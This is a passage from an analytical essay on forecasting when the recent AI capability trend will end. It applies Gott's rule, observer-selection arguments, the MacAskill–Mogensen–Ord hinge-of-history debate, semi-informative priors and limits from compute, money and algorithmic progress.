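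The plateau began in 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,529.56 km/h, according to the official entry, the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*. The federation, which ratifies flight records, has since retired the entry because its rules changed, but its *Eldon Joersz* (2016) described the record as still standing. By Gott's rule, a plateau that has lasted 50 years has a 17 per cent chance of ending within ten. Faster flight is physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but the record covers only aircraft that take off under their own power. The SR-71 itself could go faster with new engines, according to Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, and D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026), in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*,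 relay reports that NASA has been exploring whether one could fly again. These are reasons to put the chance above 17 per cent, though NASA has announced no such plan.

A trend that has slowed can also speed up again. AI Impacts (2019) found that land speed records were rising by 1.8 mph a year just before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 mph a year afterwards. An S-curve fitted to the records of wheel-driven cars would have put the ceiling too low, even though the data were good and the bend was clear.

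A forecaster can handle this by estimating separately how long the current technology has left and how likely a successor is to arrive when it runs out. Laplace's urn gives a starting figure for the second estimate. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine behind the airspeed record, so two or three handovers had succeeded, and the urn gives a 75 or 80 per cent chance that the next would too. The next handover failed. That is only weak evidence against the estimate, which allowed for failure, but it shows that a short run of successes is little assurance of another.

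The same split applies to AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fitted a sigmoid to METR's data, explains the recent growth as two overlapping curves, with gains from reasoning taking over as gains from scaling levelled off. A forecaster who predicts a lasting plateau from this must also assume that no third source of gains will follow.

### Thresholds

Many people in the AI dispute care less about when the trend ends than about whether AI will reach some level first, such as the line marked "High" on the graph that opens Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten. Gott's rule can help with that question once someone states the level as a multiple of the present one.

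Suppose a quantity has doubled every six months for seven years. A further *F*-fold rise takes log₂ *F* doublings, or ½ log₂ *F* years. The rule then gives the chance that the trend lasts that much longer.

| Rise needed | Time at the present pace | Chance that the trend lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 81% |
| 100-fold | 3.3 years | 68% |
| 1,000-fold | 5 years | 58% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10 years | 41% |

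If the longest task a system can reliably finish takes a person one working day, a 1,000-fold rise means a task of about four working years. The doubling time matters much less than it did for the total change. With a doubling time of five months, the chance of a 1,000-fold rise is 63 per cent, and with seven months it is 55 per cent. These figures are also within about a percentage point of the chance that a logistic curve's ceiling is at least that high, if the rule is used to date the curve's midpoint.

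The last row's 41 per cent chance of a million-fold rise is suspect, because such a rise would mean a task of 4,000 working years, and few people would think that so likely. The number is high because Gott's rule gives long durations a lot of weight and each extra year of doubling multiplies the level by four. With an α of 2 instead of 1, the chance of a 1,000-fold rise falls to 34 per cent and that of a million-fold rise to 17 per cent. A reader who finds even these chances too high is probably relying on some physical or economic limit rather than on the age of the trend.

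The remaining probability in each row is the chance that the trend changes shape within that row's time span, not the chance that AI never reaches the threshold. In the 1,000-fold row, it is 42 per cent over five years. Some of those changes would be accelerations, and a slowdown might only delay the crossing. If the doubling time tripled to 18 months two years from now, a 1,000-fold rise would take about 11 years instead of five. Anyone claiming that AI will never reach the threshold has to argue that the ceiling lies below it, and neither the age of the trend nor the certainty that it will flatten supports that.

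The rule also cannot be used to locate a threshold. "Human-level" and "dangerous" cannot be expressed as multiples until someone defines them in terms of a quantity on the graph, and the choice of quantity can determine the answer in advance. For example, a test score in per cent has to level off at or below 100, even if the ability it measures keeps improving.

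## Checking whether the present is a typical moment

Gott's rule assumes that the person asking has arrived at a random moment in the process, and often that isn't true. Gott himself gave the example of a wedding guest, who can't use the formula to forecast the marriage because she came to see it begin. She would be there in its first minute whether it was going to last a month or fifty years, so she has to rely on what she knows about marriages. The reverse problem arises when a tourist goes to a play because the posters announce its last night. If the play has run for two years, the rule still estimates that it will run for two more.

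A forecaster can check whether the present is a typical moment by imagining that the process had much more or much less time left, and asking whether the same person would still be asking about it at its current age. If so, the timing of the question is not evidence of how much time is left, and the forecast comes entirely from the prior, as Caves holds. The rule's estimate is too long if people are more likely to ask when little time is left, and too short if they are more likely to ask when a lot is left.

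The correction is easy to calculate with the prior behind Gott's rule. Under that prior, once the age is known, the share of the process already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If people are more likely to ask at some stages than at others, those stages get more weight. Suppose twice as many people ask during the second half of a process as during the first. The median share already over then rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and the median remaining time for a seven-year-old trend falls from 7 years to 4.2.

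### People who saw the process begin

A milder form of the wedding objection applies to Gott's visit to Berlin. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, points out that anyone born before a structure was built can see only its earliest years if it lasts a long time. Someone who is 20 when builders finish a wall, and who lives to 80, can see only its first 60 years, which is the first 6 per cent if the wall stands for a thousand years.

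Almost every adult asking about AI in 2026 was already alive when the trend began in 2019, so they can't defend the median estimate of seven more years by saying that they arrived at a random point in the trend. The estimate itself doesn't change, because the same adults would be asking in the seventh year whether the trend had two years left or two hundred.

Garisto also lists several things that a person might be a random observer of. They range from the planet, at about a billion years old, to civilisation since people began asking statistical questions like this one, at about 40 years. He doubts that anyone alive today is a random observer of any of them.

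### When the audience grows

Picking a random moment in the life of a process and picking a random one of its observers give the same distribution over time only if every moment has the same number of observers. Garisto calls that assumption unreasonable in most cases. Gott illustrates the difference with supermarket shoppers, who often find themselves in the longest queue because most of the people waiting are in long queues (reported by Ferris, 1999, in *How to Predict Everything*).

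Simpson (2016) makes the same point about countries in *Apocalypse Now?*. If we rank countries by population, Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, is near the middle. But if we rank people by the population of their country, the middle person lives in Pakistan, with 192 million. Similarly, a random person is likely to live in a crowded century, and a random observer of a growing process is likely to live near its end.

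For an audience that grows exponentially, we can work out how near.

1. Suppose the number of people asking about a process doubles every *d* years, and the process lasts *T* years.
2. The total number who have asked by year *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*) − 1.
3. Pick one of all these people at random. The chance that at least *r* years remained when they asked is the share who asked before year *T* − *r*, which is (2^((*T* − *r*)/*d*) − 1)/(2^(*T*/*d*) − 1).
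4. If the audience has doubled many times, subtracting the 1s makes almost no difference, and the chance is about 2^(−*r*/*d*).
5. This equals one half when *r* = *d*. The median observer is therefore one doubling time from the end, however long the process lasts, and 90 per cent of observers are within 3.3 doubling times of it.

The arithmetic is the same as for the computation clock, with people in place of computation. The next table shows that slower growth has a smaller effect.

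| Doublings of the audience over the whole process | Share of the process over when the median person asks | Chance of asking in the first half | Median remaining time for a seven-year-old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 7 years |
| 1 | 58% | 41% | 5 years |
| 2 | 66% | 33% | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 81% | 15% | 1.7 years |
| 14 | 93% | 0.8% | About 6 months |

The last column holds only if the size of the audience depends on how close the process is to its end. If it depends only on age, so that every trend attracts an audience of the same size in its seventh year, learning that a trend is seven years old gives no reason to expect an early end.

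### Prisoners and wardens

Some philosophers and physicists think even an audience of that second kind should shorten the forecast. Garisto uses the example of a prison to show what their view assumes. The prison has a small block of two cells and a large block of six, and every cell is full. A prisoner who learns that he is in cell 2 should think he is equally likely to be in either block, because each block has one cell with that number.

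Now suppose a warden picks a block at random, then picks one of its prisoners at random, and gets the one in cell 2. The odds are three to one that the warden chose the small block, because the chance of getting cell 2 is one in two in the small block and one in six in the large one.

If the blocks are trends and the cell numbers are places in the sequence of people who ask, an early place is evidence for a short trend only if something first picked a trend and then picked one of its observers. Someone who is just one of all the people who ask about trends is like the prisoner. Garisto finds the assumptions behind forecasts of early human extinction from birth order somewhat unreasonable. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* makes the similar objection that a person is more likely to exist if many people exist, which cancels the shift towards an early end.

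Simpson thinks this answer leads to a paradox. If everyone who uses it concludes that they live unusually early in human history, he asks, "how could the majority of people all belong to a small minority?" He calculates that the risk of a global catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year over the coming century.

The AI trend is more like the prisoner example. In 2026, many people are asking how long the trend will last because the systems have improved for seven years and are widely used. The number asking would probably be about the same if the trend had two years left or twenty.

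### Asking while the change is fast

People seldom ask how long a change will last while it is slow, but whether this shortens the estimate depends on how the change ends. Suppose the number of people who ask each year is proportional to that year's growth. On a logistic curve, growth is fastest at the midpoint. If the process runs from 1 to 99 per cent of the ceiling, half of them ask during the middle 23 per cent of the time.

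This is the only case where "middle of the curve" is literally correct. The median remaining time still equals the elapsed time, but the 50 per cent range narrows to 0.6 to 1.6 times the elapsed time, from a third to three times. For a seven-year-old trend, the range is about 4 to 11 years instead of 2.3 to 21.

On an exponential that stops abruptly, growth is fastest just before the end. If people ask how much change remains in proportion to how fast it is growing, half of them ask within the last doubling time. The result is similar if they ask out of alarm that rises with the level reached. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the curve will flatten gently or stop abruptly therefore can't say how far to shorten the estimate, or whether to shorten it at all.

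People also choose which process to ask about, and they often choose one that has just begun. Counting from the latest landmark makes a forecast too short, as with the start dates for AI. Simpson explains that this mistake is easy to make because there is always some recent landmark, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, and we can't see the ones that will come soon.

### MacAskill on the most influential people

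The AI dispute also includes a larger claim, that the present is the most important time in human history. DeBoer rejected it by counting calendar years. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more careful version of this objection.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that "we live during the hinge of history". He defines a time as influential if spending a given amount of resources directly at that time does a lot of expected good. He asks whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a 5 per cent real return, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

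Two views imply that the present is an unusually influential time. One is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. The other is that a technology such as advanced AI will soon let whoever controls it make their values permanent. MacAskill argues against both using the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live.

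If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a random person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, so an unlikely order is not in itself a reason to doubt the shuffle. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if someone concludes that they live at the hinge of history, the better explanation may be that they have reasoned badly. People pay more attention to their own time than to other times, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

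MacAskill's second argument is from past experience. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and accepted slavery as natural. That person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to spend them. He thinks the same holds, less clearly, for someone in 1920 or 1970, since scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, people in the future will have more influence than we do.

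### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different question from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast population will follow us, but Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it. If a vast future were certain, nobody would need to worry about extinction.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is vast, which completely changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who now exist or will exist.

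1. If *N* were known to be *n*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*n*.
2. Since *N* is unknown, the prior is the average of 1/*n* over all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. This is the expected value of 1/*N*.
3. The tempting shortcut is to work out the expected value of *N* and divide one by it. This gives a far smaller number, because a few enormous populations dominate the average of *N* while small populations dominate the average of 1/*N*.

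The same applies to centuries. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that humanity will last a million centuries, including this one. The expected number is about 900,000, and the shortcut of dividing one by that number gives this century about one chance in 900,000 of being the most influential of those that remain. The correct answer is just over 10 per cent, because this century is certain to be the most influential if no other follows. In Mogensen's example, a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation makes the prior at least 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

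Mogensen is right about the mathematics. MacAskill had already corrected his 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in March 2020. He now applies the prior of 1/*n* only to the claim that this century is the most influential *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. He says he chose this combined claim because people who hold either view think it is probably true if we act wisely. The claim is reasonable to assess, but a low prior for it is no reason to think that extinction this century, the danger Parfit had in mind, is unlikely.

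Mogensen also disputes the argument from past experience, which relies on the claim that people today have more influence than anyone before them. By MacAskill's own principle, that claim is also improbable, since at least 100 billion people have lived. The argument also leaves out investing. The good that people can do by investing may have risen just as fast as the good they can do by spending, in which case the historical trend is no reason to save.

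### A prior that favours earlier times

In the comments under the 2019 post, Toby Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly over the future. He agrees that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it. But he thinks the prior should fall as we move further into the future, partly because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or someone locks in its values, that can't happen again in a later century. The probability that such an event happens in a given century falls exponentially over time if the chance per century is constant, and more slowly, as in Laplace's urn, if that chance is unknown.

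This is how Ord gets his figure of about 5 per cent for the next century, or 2.5 per cent if he gives extra weight to chances near zero and one. Under his prior, every tenfold stretch of centuries has an equal chance of containing the event, given that the event hasn't happened before the stretch begins. He mistakenly calls this chance unconditional, but later correctly describes the prior as falling with the square of time.

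Ord's best point is that someone who gives his prior a weight of only one tenth, and MacAskill's nine tenths, still ends up with about 0.5 per cent. That is 500,000 times MacAskill's one in 100 million, so a tiny prior is safe only for someone almost certain that it is right.

MacAskill responds by applying Ord's method to the claim "I am the strongest person ever". The first human would have put the chance of this at 50 per cent, even knowing that billions of people would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although they should add up to one because one of the three must be the most influential. Ord replies that he would use the method only where an early event rules out later ones or the future population is radically uncertain, and not for such claims when the total population is known.

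Another commenter distinguishes the first time something happens from the time when it peaks. The first year in which anyone is named Steve probably comes early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Ord's prior suits extinction and lock-in because they are firsts, while MacAskill's is better suited to being the most influential person, which is a peak. By the end of the exchange, Ord and MacAskill agree that the prior should favour earlier times but disagree about how strongly.

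### Karnofsky's claim that every view is strange

Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that the present looks special whatever we expect to happen. He thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century, and that our descendants could then begin to settle the galaxy. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur. But someone who expects the same thing in 100,000 years also believes we are among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, and the two dates are less than a pixel apart on a chart of the galaxy's history.

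A sceptic who says humans will never spread through the galaxy has to be confident that the technology will fall short, that people will choose not to go, or that humans will go extinct first. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of these outcomes above 50 per cent, but he would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely. He concludes that we are in an odd position, because space travel looks feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty.

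Gott draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Settling the galaxy would multiply the population by about a billion, so anyone alive now would be in the first billionth of humanity. He therefore puts our chance of settling it at one in a billion. If people expect a discovery to give our species a billion-year future, he asks them why they were not born after it. His argument uses the warden's reasoning, and someone who prefers the prisoner's can reject it.

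Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument covers roughly the next 100,000 years. Spreading the probability evenly over that period would give this century a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### How much evidence it takes

Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten is a newborn who can see the Hollywood sign. The prior probability that the newborn is in Los Angeles is one in 2,000. Suppose that one Los Angeles baby in a hundred can see the sign from the ward, and that one baby in ten million elsewhere can see a convincing copy. The sight is then 100,000 times as likely in Los Angeles as elsewhere. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of Los Angeles.

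The evidence was so strong because hardly anyone outside Los Angeles would see it, even though most babies in Los Angeles wouldn't see it either. MacAskill notes that a well-run trial whose result just reaches the usual significance threshold has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The next table applies factors of 3, 100 and 10,000 to four priors.

| Prior | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 | After a factor of 10,000 |
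|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (Ord) | 14% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 (the newborn) | 0.15% | 5% | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, 2020) | 0.000003% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The choice of prior matters more here than the quality of the evidence. Given evidence that statisticians call decisive, Ord would be fairly confident that the claim is true, while MacAskill would still think it almost certainly false.

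MacAskill doubts that the evidence is even that good, because people have often felt that they lived at the hinge of history. In 2019 he supposed that people would feel this way in one century out of a hundred, which makes the Bayes factor at most 100. He thought that figure was generous, given the rise of the great religions, the Reformation and two world wars. He also quotes Li Si, a philosopher in the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

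The world economy undisputedly grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. MacAskill calculates that if growth of even 2 per cent lasted 10,000 years, the economy would have to produce, for every atom in the galaxy, 10^19 times as much as today's world economy. Growth this fast must therefore end within that time, which makes the present unusual.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, he says, we should assign at least a 10 per cent chance to it falling within these 10,000 years. Dividing that 10 per cent evenly among a hundred centuries gives this century a one in a thousand chance, a thousand times what it would get if a million centuries were all equally likely. In 2019 he put his own estimate for this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called it very unstable.

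He has since moved further, saying in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that recent progress in AI had changed his view. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. Alexander thinks people should treat priors this way, though the evidence here is less clear than a sign on a hill.

### Which way each departure moves the estimate

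The hinge-of-history debate doesn't help to estimate when the AI trend will end. Someone who accepts MacAskill's low prior should doubt forecasts in which the trend soon decides the whole human future, but the trend could stop next year or continue for decades without deciding it. Someone who rejects that prior could expect AI systems to speed up their own development, which would end the present trend by making progress faster, or expect a disaster to cut the trend short. The other ways the present could be atypical are easier to take into account.

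| Departure from a typical moment | Median compared with Gott's rule | In the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| People ask because the process has just begun | Longer | Weak, since the trend is seven years old |
| People ask because they see signs of its end | Shorter | Partly, since a forecast of flattening helped start the 2026 dispute |
| The audience grows as the end gets closer | Shorter, by as much as the last row of the audience table | No evidence that the audience depends on the time left |
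| The audience grows with age alone | No change | The likeliest description |
| People ask while the change is fast | No change if growth flattens like a logistic curve, shorter if it stops abruptly | Unknown |
| People count from the latest landmark | Longer | Possible, if the trend began before 2019 |
| The present is the most important time in history | Can't be signed | Depends on how the trend would end |

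A forecaster who has already accounted for signs that the change is nearing its end shouldn't shorten the estimate again because other people have noticed them, since that would count the same evidence twice. That leaves no strong reason to raise or lower the seven-year median.

The median is also much easier to overturn than the priors in the hinge-of-history debate. Gott's rule gives the trend a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 3.5 would raise that to an even chance. A factor of 2.9 would make it equally likely that the trend will last at least another 20 years. One ordinary trial provides evidence of about that strength, so a forecaster needs only modest knowledge of chips, money or methods to justify departing from the default.

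## Adding what is known about the process

Most people who wonder how long the AI trend will last know more than its age but have no full model of the field. They may know how a few similar trends ended, or that spending can't quadruple every year forever. They can include such facts in the estimate by adjusting the hazard rate, which is the chance that the trend ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

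### Combining the trend's age with other cases

Suppose, as Ord does, that a trend has a constant but unknown hazard rate. Nicholas Dorsch's *The Lindy Effect* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper, describes beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Here *t* is the elapsed time and *s* is a number of further years.

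1. For a known rate λ, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).
2. Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a*.
3. The chance that a trend of age *t* lasts *s* more years is the chance of reaching *t* + *s* divided by the chance of reaching *t*, which is ((*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*))^*a*.
4. Setting this to one half gives a median remaining time of (*b* + *t*) × (2^(1/*a*) − 1).

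With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, line 3 becomes *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is Gott's rule. A forecaster who starts with no idea of the scale of the rate can include evidence from similar trends by setting *a* to the number of those trends that ended and *b* to the total number of years they all ran.

The next table applies the formula to a seven-year-old trend. The two reference classes are invented.

| Evidence besides the trend's age | Median remaining time | 50% range | Chance of ending within two years |
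|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gott's rule) | 7 years | 2.3 to 21 years | 22% |
| 4 endings in 60 years | 12.7 years | 5 to 28 years | 11% |
| 20 endings in 60 years | 2.4 years | 1 to 5 years | 44% |

The forecaster in the second row has 67 years of evidence, only seven of them from the trend itself. Each further year of survival therefore adds about ten weeks to the median remaining time, compared with a full year under Gott's rule. The mean remaining time is also finite, at 22 years.

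Data from other cases also make the choice of prior matter much less. With age alone, the median remaining time was about seven years if every hazard rate was treated as equally likely, and about 60 years if every tenfold range of rates was. After four endings in 60 years, the same two priors give medians of 10 and 12.7 years.

Real reference classes are harder to find. The airspeed record provides two trends that ended, a slow rise that lasted 50 years until 1956 and a fast one that lasted the next nine years. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, adds the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000 before its growth slowed sharply. Three endings in 69 years give the AI trend a median of about 20 more years. Leaving out the 50-year case gives 11. All three trends also lasted long enough for people to remember them. A fair list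 would include trends that ended after a year or two, which would shorten the estimate by adding many endings and few years.

The formula assumes all the trends in the class share one hazard rate. If their rates differ a lot, the other trends are weaker evidence about AI, and AI's own age should count for more. The formula also assumes the rate stays constant, which is why Dorsch wouldn't use it on a car from 2005 that has never broken down.

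### A limit with a date

A known limit is different because, as with the prisoner's timer, the fact that the process has lasted until now is no evidence against the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a possible example of such a limit for AI. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028 and thinks it could slow progress more than he expects.

Suppose a forecaster in May 2026 is certain that the shortage will end the trend in two years if nothing else ends it first, and uses Gott's rule for every other cause. The trend then has a 78 per cent chance of lasting until the shortage and no chance of lasting longer, so the forecast loses its long tail. The median remaining time is two years.

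If the forecaster thinks the shortage has only a probability *q* of ending the trend, the chance that the trend lasts another *s* years is (1 − *q*) × 7/(7 + *s*) for *s* greater than two. The median is then 7 − 14*q* years for *q* up to about 36 per cent, where it reaches two years. A 10 per cent chance shortens the median from 7 years to 5.6, and a 25 per cent chance halves it to 3.5.

These figures include some of the danger twice, because the 22 per cent chance of an early end under Gott's rule already covers shortages that nobody has thought of. They are therefore best read as the low end of the estimates that the shortage could produce.

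A distant limit hardly affects the median remaining time. If a limit were certain to end the trend in 2036 if it was still going, the median would still be seven years. The limit would remove only the 41 per cent chance of the trend lasting beyond that date.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The same mathematics applies to an event that hasn't happened yet. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learned only how many researchers and how much computation the field was using, and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036.

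After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's urn gives it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving in the next 16. Gott's rule gives the same figure, 16/(64 + 16). Davidson rejects the urn because it also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year of research.

He replaces that even chance with a much lower one, based on reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build. He considers a first-year chance of anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4 per cent. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 corresponds almost exactly to *a* = 1 and *b* = 300 in the gamma formula, so the field's 64 years of failure make up less than a fifth of the evidence.

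The estimate also depends on the choice of clock. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises Davidson's central figure from 4 to 8 per cent, and counting computation raises it to 15, because he expected both to grow quickly before 2036. He combines the three clocks using starting weights that he says he set by intuition: 30 per cent on each clock and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how likely the absence of AGI so far was under each option, which gives about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18.

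He also concludes that 64 years of failure are only weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who put the chance below about 5 per cent must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson meant people to start from the 8 per cent and add other evidence, and his isolated forecaster hasn't seen what the systems can do. Alexander has seen it, and he gives a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. The definitions differ slightly, but going from 8 to 50 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 11. Chatbots went from a curiosity to doing paid work in five years, which could reasonably be evidence that strong.

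### Alexander's dilemma for sceptics

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander challenged sceptics either to defend a model of AI progress or, if they treat AI as a black box, to start from Lindy's law. Those with a model should be able to give projected growth in data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing work such as the AI Futures Timeline Model goes wrong.

Some sceptics base their forecasts on models. In April 2025, Erdil, then at the AI data group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He reasoned as follows.

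1. Wages for work that people could do remotely come to roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI revenue would have to reach about that level.
2. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would get there in seven to eight years.
3. Growth that fast usually slows as revenue rises. Internet companies' revenue doubled ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following 25 years.
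4. If the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling, the date moves out to about two decades.

Erdil still gave a 30 per cent chance to full automation within ten years. He chose the 30 per cent slowdown in step 4 himself, and it falls between steady exponential growth and the straight line that Nvidia's revenue had followed since early 2023. People can dispute that choice, but Erdil has done what Alexander asks.

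Most people fit neither of Alexander's descriptions, and the dilemma is weakest for them. Someone who knows of four endings in 60 years should have a median estimate of about 13 years, and someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a shortage in 2028 should have one of three and a half years. Neither should use seven years, even though they have no model of AI progress.

Knowing something about the process still doesn't justify a vague expectation that the trend will end soon. To reach an even chance of an end within two years, a sceptic needs to claim either a 36 per cent chance of a specific stop or a reference class with about 24 endings in 60 years, in which the typical trend lasts two or three years. Other people can check claims like these, and Alexander mainly wanted sceptics to make them.

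A sceptic could also refuse to forecast a trend whose causes nobody understands. That position is consistent, but a sceptic who takes it cannot predict that the trend will stop before it reaches the alarming level.

Alexander uses partial knowledge of the process in his own forecast. He puts the chance of AI that could do most knowledge work at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's model, prefers its later estimates partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", and leaves room for being wrong about everything.

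### Money, chips and algorithms

Money is the limit whose timing is easiest to estimate. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's spending is tripling annually. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would pass 1 per cent of world output in about two and a half years and all of it in under six. This growth therefore has to slow before about 2032, and probably by 2029 or 2030.

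Epoch AI estimates that three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. By taking over all the other chips, they could have quadrupled their computing power, which is one year's growth at Anthropic's rate. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories make chips and utilities supply electricity.

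A limit on computation ends the AI trend only if progress depends on computation, and much of the progress comes from better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI finds that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and outsiders had usually guessed too high.

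Researchers combine the two sources of progress into "effective compute", the computation a model would have needed to perform as well with the old methods. If training computation grows fourfold a year, as Sevilla and colleagues found, and methods improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and doubles every 2.6 months. The next table shows what happens when computation stops growing.

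| Computation used in training | Progress in methods | Doubling time of effective compute | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing fourfold a year | Continues at sixfold a year | 2.6 months | Same |
| Stops growing | Continues at sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 1.8 times as long |
| Stops growing | Falls to half its pace | 9.3 months | 3.5 times as long |

If an era ends when the doubling time changes by a factor of three, a complete halt in the growth of computation wouldn't end this one unless it also slowed progress in methods to about half its pace or less.

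Erdil thinks that could easily happen, because researchers need computation to test new methods, and many of the best methods work only in very large models. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training runs are smaller than people assumed. So a forecaster should take the money limit seriously, but allow for a good chance that the trend continues despite it.

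People could also choose a limit. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the laboratories agree on limits to their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would not go past a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but thinks that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The trend's seven-year record doesn't help predict whether the laboratories will reach such an agreement, because nobody was proposing one for most of that time.

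### What the laboratories measure

The companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the coding for the software that runs finished models.

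OpenAI had said in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned in that post that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest.

Naam uses OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue against extrapolation. He says that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. In his widest comparison, benchmark scores imply that the best model as of 1 September can do tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. He says this is 133 times the length that OpenAI found inside the company and 177 times Google's figure, or about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

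A gap like this delays reaching a threshold but doesn't show that the trend is ending. Naam finds a 33-fold gap when he compares like models. At one doubling every six months, that is five doublings, or two and a half years. A 133-fold gap is seven doublings, or three and a half years. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is more relevant to how long the trend will last. If that slower growth continues, task length is increasing much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. But the finding covers only four months, and OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks doubled over a period that includes them.

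### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI might also end the trend by speeding up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the pace changed in April 2024. METR then estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled again after October 2025.

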